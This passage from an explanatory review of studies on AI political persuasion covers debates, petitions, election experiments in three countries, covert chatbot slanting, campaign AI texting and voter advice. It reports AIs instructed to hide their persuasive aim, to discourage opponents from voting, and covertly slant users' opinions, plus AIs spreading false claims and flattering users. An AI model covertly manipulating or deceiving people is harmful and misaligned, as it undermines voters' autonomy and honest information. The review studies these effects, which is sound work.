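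Part of AI's lead may be specific to typed conversation. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, whereas people speak at around 150. In a spoken conversation, an AI system would have to talk at a pace the listener could follow, so it could not say much more than a person. The website also blocked pasting, and the human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker able to paste prepared answers would have been faster.

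If AI is more persuasive than people because it writes quickly, the developer of the most advanced model may have only a small advantage over its rivals, since every modern language model writes quickly. Human campaigners would be at a disadvantage, but they could use AI themselves. The gap between Claude and Grok shows that models still differ, though not necessarily because one is more capable in general.

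### Is it the number of claims?

The researchers think speed helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Slowing the AI down also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in how persuasive they were.

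This account also suggests a limit. If claims explain the whole 4.2-point difference between the fast and slow versions, each doubling adds about 2.6 points:

4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6

Another 2.6 points would take about 74 claims. At the AI's average number of words per claim, a person would have to read about 3,800 words, which few people would do without being paid.

But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims, or 54 percent, which implies four or five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many, yet was only as persuasive as they were. Perhaps the long waits made it less persuasive, or perhaps a claim has more effect when a skilled person chooses it.

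The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues used the same instruction to rely on facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction may have helped Claude slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations with prominent sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, while those in which the model suggested a concrete step, such as calling a state representative, were associated with much larger changes. The causation may run the other way, since a model is more likely to suggest a next step to someone who already seems convinced. The researchers also rated how prominent the evidence was without counting claims, so they did not test the same idea directly. Still, telling a model to use facts is evidently not a reliable way to make it more persuasive.

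Confidence may also help explain AI's advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders steer people towards particular answers in a quiz. People followed Claude 67.5 percent of the time and the human persuaders 59.9 percent, and the gap was wider when the suggested answer was wrong. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Claude's more confident language. In the experiments with debaters, however, the AI used fewer emphatic words than the people did, and controlling for such language did not reduce its lead. The effect of slowing the AI down is better evidence because the researchers varied speed and length directly, whereas the case for confidence rests on comparing texts afterward.

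### Signing and giving

A change of opinion matters less if nobody acts on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and child poverty. Signing meant entering their name and email address on a separate website and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. The people asked to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had discussed something neutral. In the first experiment, they also gave the organisation an extra 4.9 percent of their bonus payment.

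The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. The researchers conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour, but these correlations are weak support for that because they rest on so few data points. By a standard calculation, the first is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the second with values from about −0.6 to 0.8.

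The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it raised signatures the least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised them by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did, so most of the effect on signing was mobilisation rather than persuasion.

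AI also beat professional canvassers at raising donations. In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. However, the canvassers were typing rather than speaking, and donating a bonus you have just received is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

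### Attention, time and opponents

Researchers paid the participants in all these experiments. Many talked for longer than they had to, so people may enjoy such conversations once they begin. But in ordinary use the subject may seldom come up, as in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

Most participants also didn't know that the model had instructions to change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how much this matters in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They used a newer OpenAI model with the fact-based instruction and 60 issues on which opinions had proved easy to change. Support rose by 12.6 points when people received no warning and by 13.1 when a label told them they were talking to AI. When they could also read the model's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, support rose by only 6.3 points.

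Effects are largest when measured within minutes. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. In the study that tested debaters, researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. That left AI ahead by 1.5 points. AI's effect on donations had disappeared when people received a new bonus to give away. Fading matters less for things people do on the spot, because a signature still counts after the signer has lost interest. It matters more for a campaign that talks to people in September and needs their votes in November.

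Finally, the AI and the debaters never faced each other. Each participant heard only one of them, arguing one side of the issue, so the experiments show which persuader moves people further when no one argues the other side.

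## Can a conversation with an AI change a vote?

A few minutes of conversation with an AI can change which candidate some people say they will vote for. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports experiments on the 2024 American presidential race, elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure. In the American race, about two more people in every hundred chose the AI's candidate after the conversation. The effects in Canada and Poland were several times larger, but none of the experiments measured actual votes.

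### The experiments

The American experiment ran in late August and early September 2024, with 2,306 people from online survey panels. They rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to their vote and explained why. The AI received their answers and could search the web. It argued for either Harris or Trump, chosen at random, in three exchanges that took about eight minutes in total. Participants then rated the candidates again.

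The AI had instructions to be polite and to rely on facts. It tried to win support for its candidate, get that candidate's supporters to vote, and discourage the opponent's supporters from voting.

According to the study's supplement, the researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how people and AI interact. Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the study reports instead that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the AI's instructions halved its effect, so a chatbot that openly worked for a campaign might persuade fewer people than this one did.

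In 2025, Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before two more national elections. In Canada, 1,530 people discussed the Liberal leader Mark Carney and the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people discussed the presidential candidates Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. These conversations were all about a policy rather than a candidate's personal quality. In the Massachusetts experiment, just before the November 2024 vote, about 500 people discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic substances.

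### How far people moved

The table shows the difference between people who talked to opposing AIs. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets, and the Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI.

| Election | Preference (points out of 100) | Would vote for the first candidate (percentage points) | Would vote for the second candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Harris, Trump | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 | 2.2 |
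| Canada: Carney, Poilievre | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland, first round: Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Poland, runoff: Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | – | 11.4 | 13.3 |

The candidate experiments had no control group, so each figure combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates. In Canada, one AI moved people 4.6 points towards Carney and the other moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In Poland, each AI moved people by about 5.2 points. If the two American AIs were equally effective, each moved people by only about 1.4 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a conversation increased support for a candidate by two or three points, but that is the gap between people who talked to opposing AIs.

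Opinion on the ballot measure moved furthest, though the researchers measured support on a 100-point scale rather than yes-or-no votes. Among people who started between 20 and 80, those who talked to an AI in favour ended 22.7 points higher than those who talked to an AI against, or about 11 points for each AI. Compared with a control group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation, with an interval from 6 to 24, while strong supporters moved only 5.6 points away from it.

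### Preferences and votes

Because people can warm to a candidate without switching their vote, Lin and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if the election were held that day, including voting for a third party or not voting. The pro-Harris AI raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points (interval 1.2 to 3.1), and the pro-Trump AI raised the share choosing Trump by 1.4 points (0.6 to 2.3).

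Some of this was probably mobilisation. The AI gained votes among its candidate's supporters as well as among opponents, and those supporters also rated themselves about two and a half points more likely to vote on a 100-point scale. Its attempts to discourage opponents from voting had no detectable effect.

Americans' feelings about the two parties did not change either. The groups that had talked to opposing AIs differed by 0.0 points in warmth towards Democrats and 0.3 points towards Republicans. In Canada, the AIs also changed feelings about the parties, by 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives.

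*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the published exchange between the researchers and the journal's referees, reports that in Canada and Poland the AI's candidate gained about ten percentage points among people who had not supported that candidate at first. In one reply, the researchers describe these people as having planned to vote for "the other candidate", but in another they call them "initial non-supporters", a group that could include undecided voters and supporters of smaller parties. The figure therefore does not show that one in ten voters abandoned the candidate's main opponent.

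By the measure in the table, the effects on votes in Canada and in the first round in Poland were about three times as large as in the United States. A referee compared the ten percent above with two percent in the United States, which implies a fivefold difference, but the American figure covers all participants.

In the United States, the two AIs together changed the margin between the candidates by 5.3 points (3.1 + 2.2), an average of about 2.6 points each. The average was about nine points in Canada and about twelve in the Polish runoff.

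### What remained after a month

Between 30 and 63 days after the American conversations, 1,936 participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues report that just over a third of the change in preference remained. Vargiu and Nai take this as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and inconsequential.

The estimate is less solid than it sounds. Lin and colleagues tested whether the people who moved most during the conversation were also the furthest from their starting point a month later, after adjusting for where they had started, rather than comparing the people who had talked to opposing AIs. The coefficient was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44.

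But random error in people's answers can produce a similar number. Suppose a woman's true position is 60. She carelessly answers 55 before the conversation, then 60 afterward and 60 again a month later. She seems to have made a lasting five-point move, although her opinion never changed. If everyone's opinion is stable, with variance T across people, and each answer contains independent random error with variance e, the expected coefficient is:

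T ÷ (2T + e)

When the errors are small, this is close to one half. A coefficient of 0.34 could therefore appear even if the AI had persuaded nobody. Lin and colleagues checked their method with simulations, but they treated every change during the simulated conversations as a real change of opinion, so they could not have detected this problem.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, 26 percent of the effect on preference remained, a gap of about 0.75 points between the two AIs that was not significantly different from zero. The results for votes were inconsistent. The gap in Harris's share was still 3.0 points (0.4 to 5.5), almost the same as at first, while the gap in Trump's share had fallen to 0.0 (−2.6 to 2.6). Nothing in the design explains why one effect would last and the other disappear, so the difference is probably due to chance. Together,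 the two results suggest that about half of the effect on votes remained, with a wide margin of error.

These results are compatible with the finding of minimal effects. If each American AI initially gained about 1.8 votes per hundred conversations, and a quarter to a half of that lasted, the remaining effect would be between half a point and one point, close to Kalla and Broockman's estimate of 0.58 points for personal contact late in a campaign. The larger Canadian and Polish effects would be harder to reconcile with that estimate, but the researchers did not follow up with those participants, so we don't know how much of the effects lasted.

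### Four times as persuasive as advertisements?

News coverage of the study often repeated that the American conversations were about four times as persuasive as political advertisements. Vargiu and Nai's benchmark is a study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in which presidential advertisements from 2016 moved vote choice by 0.7 points. Dividing the 2.9-point gap in preferences by 0.7 gives about four, but the two figures measure different things. The 2.9 points are the difference between two opposing AIs on a preference scale, while the 0.7 points are the effect on vote choice of seeing a campaign advertisement instead of a placebo.

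Comparing votes with votes gives a lower ratio. One AI gained its candidate 1.4 to 2.1 points, which is two or three times the advertisements' effect. Even this is very uncertain, because the interval for the advertisements runs from −0.7 to 2.1. For opinions, the advantage almost disappears. The advertisements moved ratings of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, which equals 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 1.4 for each AI. (The AI study's scale set the two candidates against each other, so this comparison isn't exact either.)

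The conversations also look less exceptional next to other benchmarks. An eight-minute conversation with the AI moved votes about as much as the best of a thousand presidential advertisements would have in Swayable's tests. Its 2.6-point effect on the margin falls between the effects of the messages about Trump and about Biden that Broockman and Kalla tested in 2020.

In all these studies, people answered soon after receiving the message, so none of the ratios can be applied to election day. During the review, Lin and colleagues drafted a passage for the article, which appears in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, describing their effects as "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, especially in the American race. The Canadian and Polish effects were much larger, but American advertisements are a poor benchmark for them, since an advertisement might also have more effect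 on Canadians or Poles.

### Why the elections differ

The informational explanation for small campaign effects predicts roughly this pattern. Americans had heard about Trump for years and already knew a fair amount about Harris, so the AI could tell them little that was new. But Carney had entered party politics only that year, and probably few people in Massachusetts had long-held opinions about legalising psychedelics.

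Party cues probably matter too, since opinions shifted most on the ballot measure, which had no party label. But the presence of labels can't explain the difference between the United States and Canada, because the Canadian question listed each party beside its leader's name. Canadians may feel less loyal to their parties than Americans do.

When Lin and colleagues told the AI not to use facts and evidence, the gap in preferences fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In Poland, telling it not to tailor its arguments to the person hardly changed the gap. This suggests that people were learning from the AI, though not everything they learned was true. In all three countries, the AIs that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the AIs were equally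 persuasive when their claims were false.

However, the test didn't isolate the effect of facts, because the instructions banned critical thinking and reasoned argument as well as facts. One referee called this "extremely lobotomizing". One of the resulting messages compared Carney to a ship's captain and then to a skilled gardener. People may have been unmoved because the messages were vague, whether or not any particular fact would have persuaded them.

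The experiments also differed in ways that made the American effect look smaller. Half of the Americans discussed a candidate's personal qualities, which worked less well than discussing policy. Among those who discussed policy, the gap in preferences was about 3.8 points, which is the better figure to compare with the ten points in Canada. Many Americans had also started at 0 or 100, and an AI cannot raise a candidate's score above the maximum. Lin and colleagues add that the American AI may have sent mixed messages, because it was trying both to win over opponents and to keep them from voting. The 22.7-point gap on the ballot measure leaves out everyone with strong views, which makes it look larger beside the results for candidates.

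The best comparison comes from within Poland, because the country, the candidates and the AI stayed the same. After a single conversation, people answered questions about both rounds of the election. About half chose Trzaskowski or Nawrocki for the first round, and about 85 percent did for the runoff, when no other candidate would be available. The effect on Nawrocki's vote more than doubled, from 6.3 to 13.3 points, and the effect on Trzaskowski's rose slightly. Many people were now choosing between candidates who were not their first choice, and they seem to have been easier to persuade. The researchers had not planned this analysis beforehand.

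Weak preferences therefore probably explain part of the difference between the elections. The study can't show whether a preference was weak because people knew little or because they felt little loyalty. A better test would have one AI argue with voters in one American state, with some about the presidential race and with others about the race for state treasurer.

### Since the 2025 study

Lin and colleagues told participants about the persuasion before the elections, because they did not want to affect the results. That was the ethical choice, but the study therefore could not show whether anyone voted differently. The 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues, and the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, do not answer that question either, because none of them tested the choice between candidates or measured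 an actual vote.

Campaigns have started using the technology anyway. Just before the November 2026 midterms, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number were using AI to text with voters, sometimes to change their minds. One candidate doing this was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". Voters were also starting conversations with AI themselves, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that some chatbots recommended candidates.

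A campaign that already texts voters this way could measure the effect on real votes by randomly choosing which precincts receive the messages, as Pons did with canvassing in France.

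## Does AI persuasion work outside paid experiments?

In ordinary use, AI systems seem to change few political opinions, because people rarely talk to them about politics and a passing remark persuades much less than a conversation. Campaigns that use AI to text voters have a conversation with perhaps one in a hundred people they contact. Voters who ask a chatbot for advice differ because they raise the subject themselves and may be about to vote.

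### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

A company that controls a popular chatbot could try to influence its users by slanting what it tells them. A crude example occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a much subtler version in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

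Researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined a chatbot platform the researchers had built. It worked much like the commercial ones, with web search and voice, and people could import their preferences from the assistant they already used. After at least four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject was relevant. Another 1,106 people used an unmodified chatbot. The other 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

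The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. Both choices should have made persuasion easier than it would be in an election.

| Movement towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
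|---|---|---|
| Opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Opinion (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, yes or no (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95 percent intervals. The covert effect passed the preregistered one-tailed test (P = 0.025), but its interval just touches zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no significant effect and no sign that one was building up.

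Even the open conversation had less effect on these voters than on people from a paid survey site. There, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. People who answer surveys for money may be easier to persuade than other voters. The voters on the platform had also answered a question about basic income every week, which may have made their opinions firmer.

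### Why the covert effect was so small

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it do so. The researchers then showed everyone on the platform an economics news story and suggested topics about money. By the end, 60 percent had encountered the subject. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

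The chatbot would have had even fewer opportunities to discuss other political subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3 percent of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems and 4.5 percent for everyday questions about money and work.

Some mentions were too hedged to count as an argument. Only about half the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued for its assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect among the people it reached:

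0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

The number of words probably isn't the main reason. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. But people who encountered the subject covertly did so in nearly four conversations on average, so they read roughly 200 words about it in total. They read those words in fragments over several weeks, while trying to do something else.

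Part of the gap is probably due to the effect fading over time. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to persuade them in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those whose conversations had given it a chance in the previous seven days. This is only weak evidence, because the estimates are imprecise and people's own behaviour determined which group they were in.

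People answered immediately after the open conversation, so its effect had no time to fade. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. We therefore don't know how much of the open conversation's effect of 0.36 standard deviations would have lasted. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 percent of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, the open conversation's effect would fall to 0.14 standard deviations, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten.

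Velez and colleagues also report that the effect was no larger among people with more exposure, but this is weak evidence that exposure makes no difference. They used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion the chatbot would get. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. If every conversation had the same effect, this difference of about one conversation would make the effect only 0.03 standard deviations larger in the first group, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

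A determined company could go further than the researchers, who deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and did not train it to be persuasive. However, a pushier chatbot would be easier to catch. Even with this one, users in the covert group rated the platform as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not send significantly fewer messages. Outsiders could also detect a slant by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers over time.

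### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign has no chatbot that millions of people already use, so it must pay to start each conversation. Chen and colleagues based both of their 2025 estimates, $48 to $74 per persuaded person for AI and $100 for conventional advertising, on one simple formula:

cost per persuaded person = cost of one exposure ÷ share of people it persuades

For advertising, they used a price of $50 per thousand views on YouTube, or five cents a view. In their survey experiment, a video had raised support for an immigration policy by about five percentage points a month later. They assumed that it would have only 1 percent of that effect in real life, so it would persuade one viewer in 2,000:

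$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

For AI, they ran small trials to find out what a conversation costs, and assumed that it would have the full five-point effect.

| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 to take part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Advertisements on Meta with no payment | $3.68 | $74 |

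The comparison therefore cuts the effect of advertising by 99 percent but leaves the effect of AI unchanged. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the 1 percent figure conservative. It was the lowest answer in a survey of 12 academics and campaign professionals, whose median answer was 14 percent. At 14 percent, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded person. According to Google's data, YouTube advertising costs $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. At those prices, persuading one person would cost $5 to $16 even if advertisements kept only 1 percent of their effect.

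Persuading people with AI costs much more if its effect also shrinks outside the survey. If a conversation kept 14 percent of its survey effect, persuading one person would cost between $340 and $530. Even compared with advertising at $100 per person persuaded, AI is cheaper only if a conversation keeps at least half to three-quarters of its survey effect, depending on how the campaign finds people. The covert experiment didn't measure how much of the effect remains, because it tested brief remarks instead of full conversations.

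These prices are also for changing an opinion rather than winning a vote. If a conversation still gains a candidate between half a vote and one vote per hundred people after a month or two, as it probably did in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, a vote in a presidential race would cost roughly $240 to $740. Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that a presidential vote won by television costs $170, and Sides and colleagues estimate $365. AI would then not be clearly cheaper than television, even if people drawn in by an advertisement responded like paid participants. That assumption is generous. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people from the survey site engaged more with the chatbot than people who came from Meta.

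The advertisement offering $1 reached 8,253 people, of whom 73, fewer than one in a hundred, sent the chatbot at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Chen and colleagues conclude that conventional advertising is much easier to expand, but by their own estimate, a month of YouTube advertising to 42 million people would persuade only 21,000 if advertisements keep 1 percent of their effect. Their conclusion makes more sense if advertisements keep more. At 14 percent, the same month would persuade 294,000.

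### Campaigns that text with AI

Text messages give campaigns a cheaper way to start a conversation. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a person nearly always writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. Convos, a company that sells the technology, tells campaigns to open with a sentence or two and a question instead of the usual message, which its co-founder Andrew Missey describes in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* as a "big block of information followed by a link". Convos told NPR that it had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about fifty by July 2026.

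One of its clients was Defend Our Courts, a group that backed the liberal judge Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. The group texted voters it had identified as undecided, offering to answer questions about Taylor's record. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded, which is about 1 percent.

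Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in the business, gave NPR similar numbers, with two and a half million texts leading to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Santalucia said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. That would mean at least 125,000 replies if each text went to a different person, so most replies were presumably too short to count as conversations. Santalucia said that 10 to 20 percent of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts, and a few talk for hours.

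At these reply rates, even a very persuasive AI would win few votes. Suppose 10 percent of the people who replied in Wisconsin had switched to Taylor, which is about the immediate effect on initial non-supporters in Lin and colleagues' Canadian and Polish experiments. Taylor would have gained about 1,000 votes, or less than 0.1 percentage points among the people who received a text. The 99 percent who didn't reply may have read the opening message, but its effect is probably closer to that of a leaflet than that of a conversation.

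The figures from both companies' campaigns are claims by people who sell or use the technology, and the figures count replies rather than votes. Taylor's easy win isn't evidence that the texts worked, because there was no control group of randomly chosen voters who didn't get them.

Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". A woman in Cleveland who was getting up to five political texts a day told NPR that they made her "super, super annoyed" and that she could not tell who had sent them.

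Campaigns may have good reasons to use AI anyway. It answers within seconds, in any language. CBS News reports that it also records what voters care about, which a campaign can use to plan its other messages. But Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a texting company that works for progressive groups, told NPR that a chatbot speaking for a candidate could give false information, or that someone could lead it into saying something horrific. California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant, which may make people more guarded.

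### Advice that voters ask for

While campaign texts try to start conversations with people who weren't looking for one, some voters turn to AI themselves for help deciding how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours one September evening going through the races on his ballot with ChatGPT. David Rand of Cornell University, who co-authored several experiments on AI persuasion, has also used AI this way. Before a local school board election, he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidates were the best match, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

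The two kinds of conversation aren't always easy to tell apart. Tom Carroll of Convos told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who receives one of its texts can write back with questions for the rest of the campaign, and called the product "just as much a tool for the voter". But Convos's AI answers with the campaign's own material, while a voter who opens ChatGPT probably expects neutral help.

About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by NPR. In the last week of September 2026, however, only 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Velez and colleagues cite these figures from an analysis by Anthropic, which makes Claude. It covered 250,000 conversations, so only about 25 asked for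 a recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also finds that people use Claude for information rather than recommendations, and that they seek more information near elections.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in the eight weeks before an election. If 0.51 percent of all conversations are about the election, and they are spread evenly among users, the chance that this person has at least one is:

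1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.34

By the same calculation, fewer than one in a hundred such users would ask for a recommendation. The true shares could be lower, because some people return to the subject repeatedly, or higher, because interest grows as the election approaches.

Chatbot advice avoids most of the obstacles that weaken campaign messages. A voter who asks for it is paying attention and may fill in the ballot the same evening, before any effect can fade. Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for lower-office races that get little news coverage, where new information has the most effect.

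A test on the platform that Velez and colleagues built suggests how much a slanted answer might matter. In July 2026, before the experiment on basic income, they gave participants an incentive to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to a randomly chosen group that social media is good for mental health, and gave everyone else a balanced account. People who got the one-sided version were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media afterwards than the others. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable after about nine weeks.

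That is five times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks about basic income, and about half the effect of the open conversation. The researchers had not preregistered this test, and the participants discussed social media because of the incentive, not because they needed advice. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can persuade people covertly once they are talking about the subject. So the near-zero result for basic income is reassuring about subjects people don't raise, but much less reassuring about subjects they ask about.

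Chatbot advice may also leave many votes unchanged. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out information that strengthens a voter's existing leaning, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Velez and colleagues add that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and so usually the hardest to persuade. Their engagement is less of an obstacle to persuasion in a county council race, where even engaged voters may know nothing about the candidates.

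The companies that build the chatbots have most of the power to slant this advice. OpenAI says it monitors its models for political bias. Anthropic tested Claude with more than 600 questions about the midterms and other election topics to see whether it would search the web for current information, but a chatbot can be up to date and still favour one side. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers studying chatbots' answers about elections think it is too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

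Campaigns are also looking for ways to influence chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web depends on what it finds, so a campaign might change the chatbot's answers by changing the sources. NOTUS reports that the two chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign have built a tool called Caucus AI, which records the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok give about candidates in each state and the sources they use. If campaigns learn to shape those sources, they could reach voters who would never answer a campaign's text.

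## Do audiences learn to resist persuasion?

People probably become harder to persuade as they get used to a method, but nobody has measured how quickly this happens with AI. Telling people that a chatbot has a motive to persuade them, or that it is biased against their party, cuts its persuasive effect by a quarter to a half, while telling them only that it is an AI barely changes the effect.

### Three kinds of resistance

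Friestad and Wright (1994) argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that earlier theories had ignored what people know about persuasion. Consumers form ideas about what marketers want and which tactics they use, and draw on these ideas when deciding how to respond. Someone who has learned that "only two left at this price" is a sales tactic will give the next such message less weight, and may think less of the seller.

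Reactance is a more emotional response than persuasion knowledge. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in the 1960s that people who feel pushed want to reassert their freedom to choose, sometimes by doing the opposite of what the persuader wants. They may reject a good argument just because the source is pushy, even if someone with persuasion knowledge might accept part of it despite the source's bias.

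In *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier emphasises that people judge whether a source is competent and well-meaning, and revise that judgement as they learn more. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that if this is right, most experiments on AI may overestimate its effects, because participants use the system only once and cannot learn how reliable it is. If repeated use builds unearned trust, the same experiments may underestimate its effects.

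On all three accounts, resistance depends partly on how much persuasion people encounter. People have little chance to learn about a rare tactic, but once many campaigns adopt it, voters start to recognise it, journalists write about it and opponents warn against it. Studies of a new tactic may therefore overstate its later effect. That would fit Pons's view that canvassing worked in France because it was new.

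As an illustration, suppose a new method moves opinion by 4 points in its first campaign and loses a fifth of its remaining effect with each campaign cycle:

effect in cycle n = 4 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose a campaign has an effect of 4 points in the first cycle, and the effect shrinks by one fifth each cycle as audiences learn to resist. It would be 3.2 points in the second cycle, 2.6 in the third and 2.0 in the fourth. A forecast for the fourth cycle based on an experiment in the first would be about double the actual effect. The rate of one fifth is invented, and the true rate could be much lower. Slow learning would also offer little protection against a developer that needed to win only once, because the first campaign would have the full 4-point effect.

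### Wear-out in advertising

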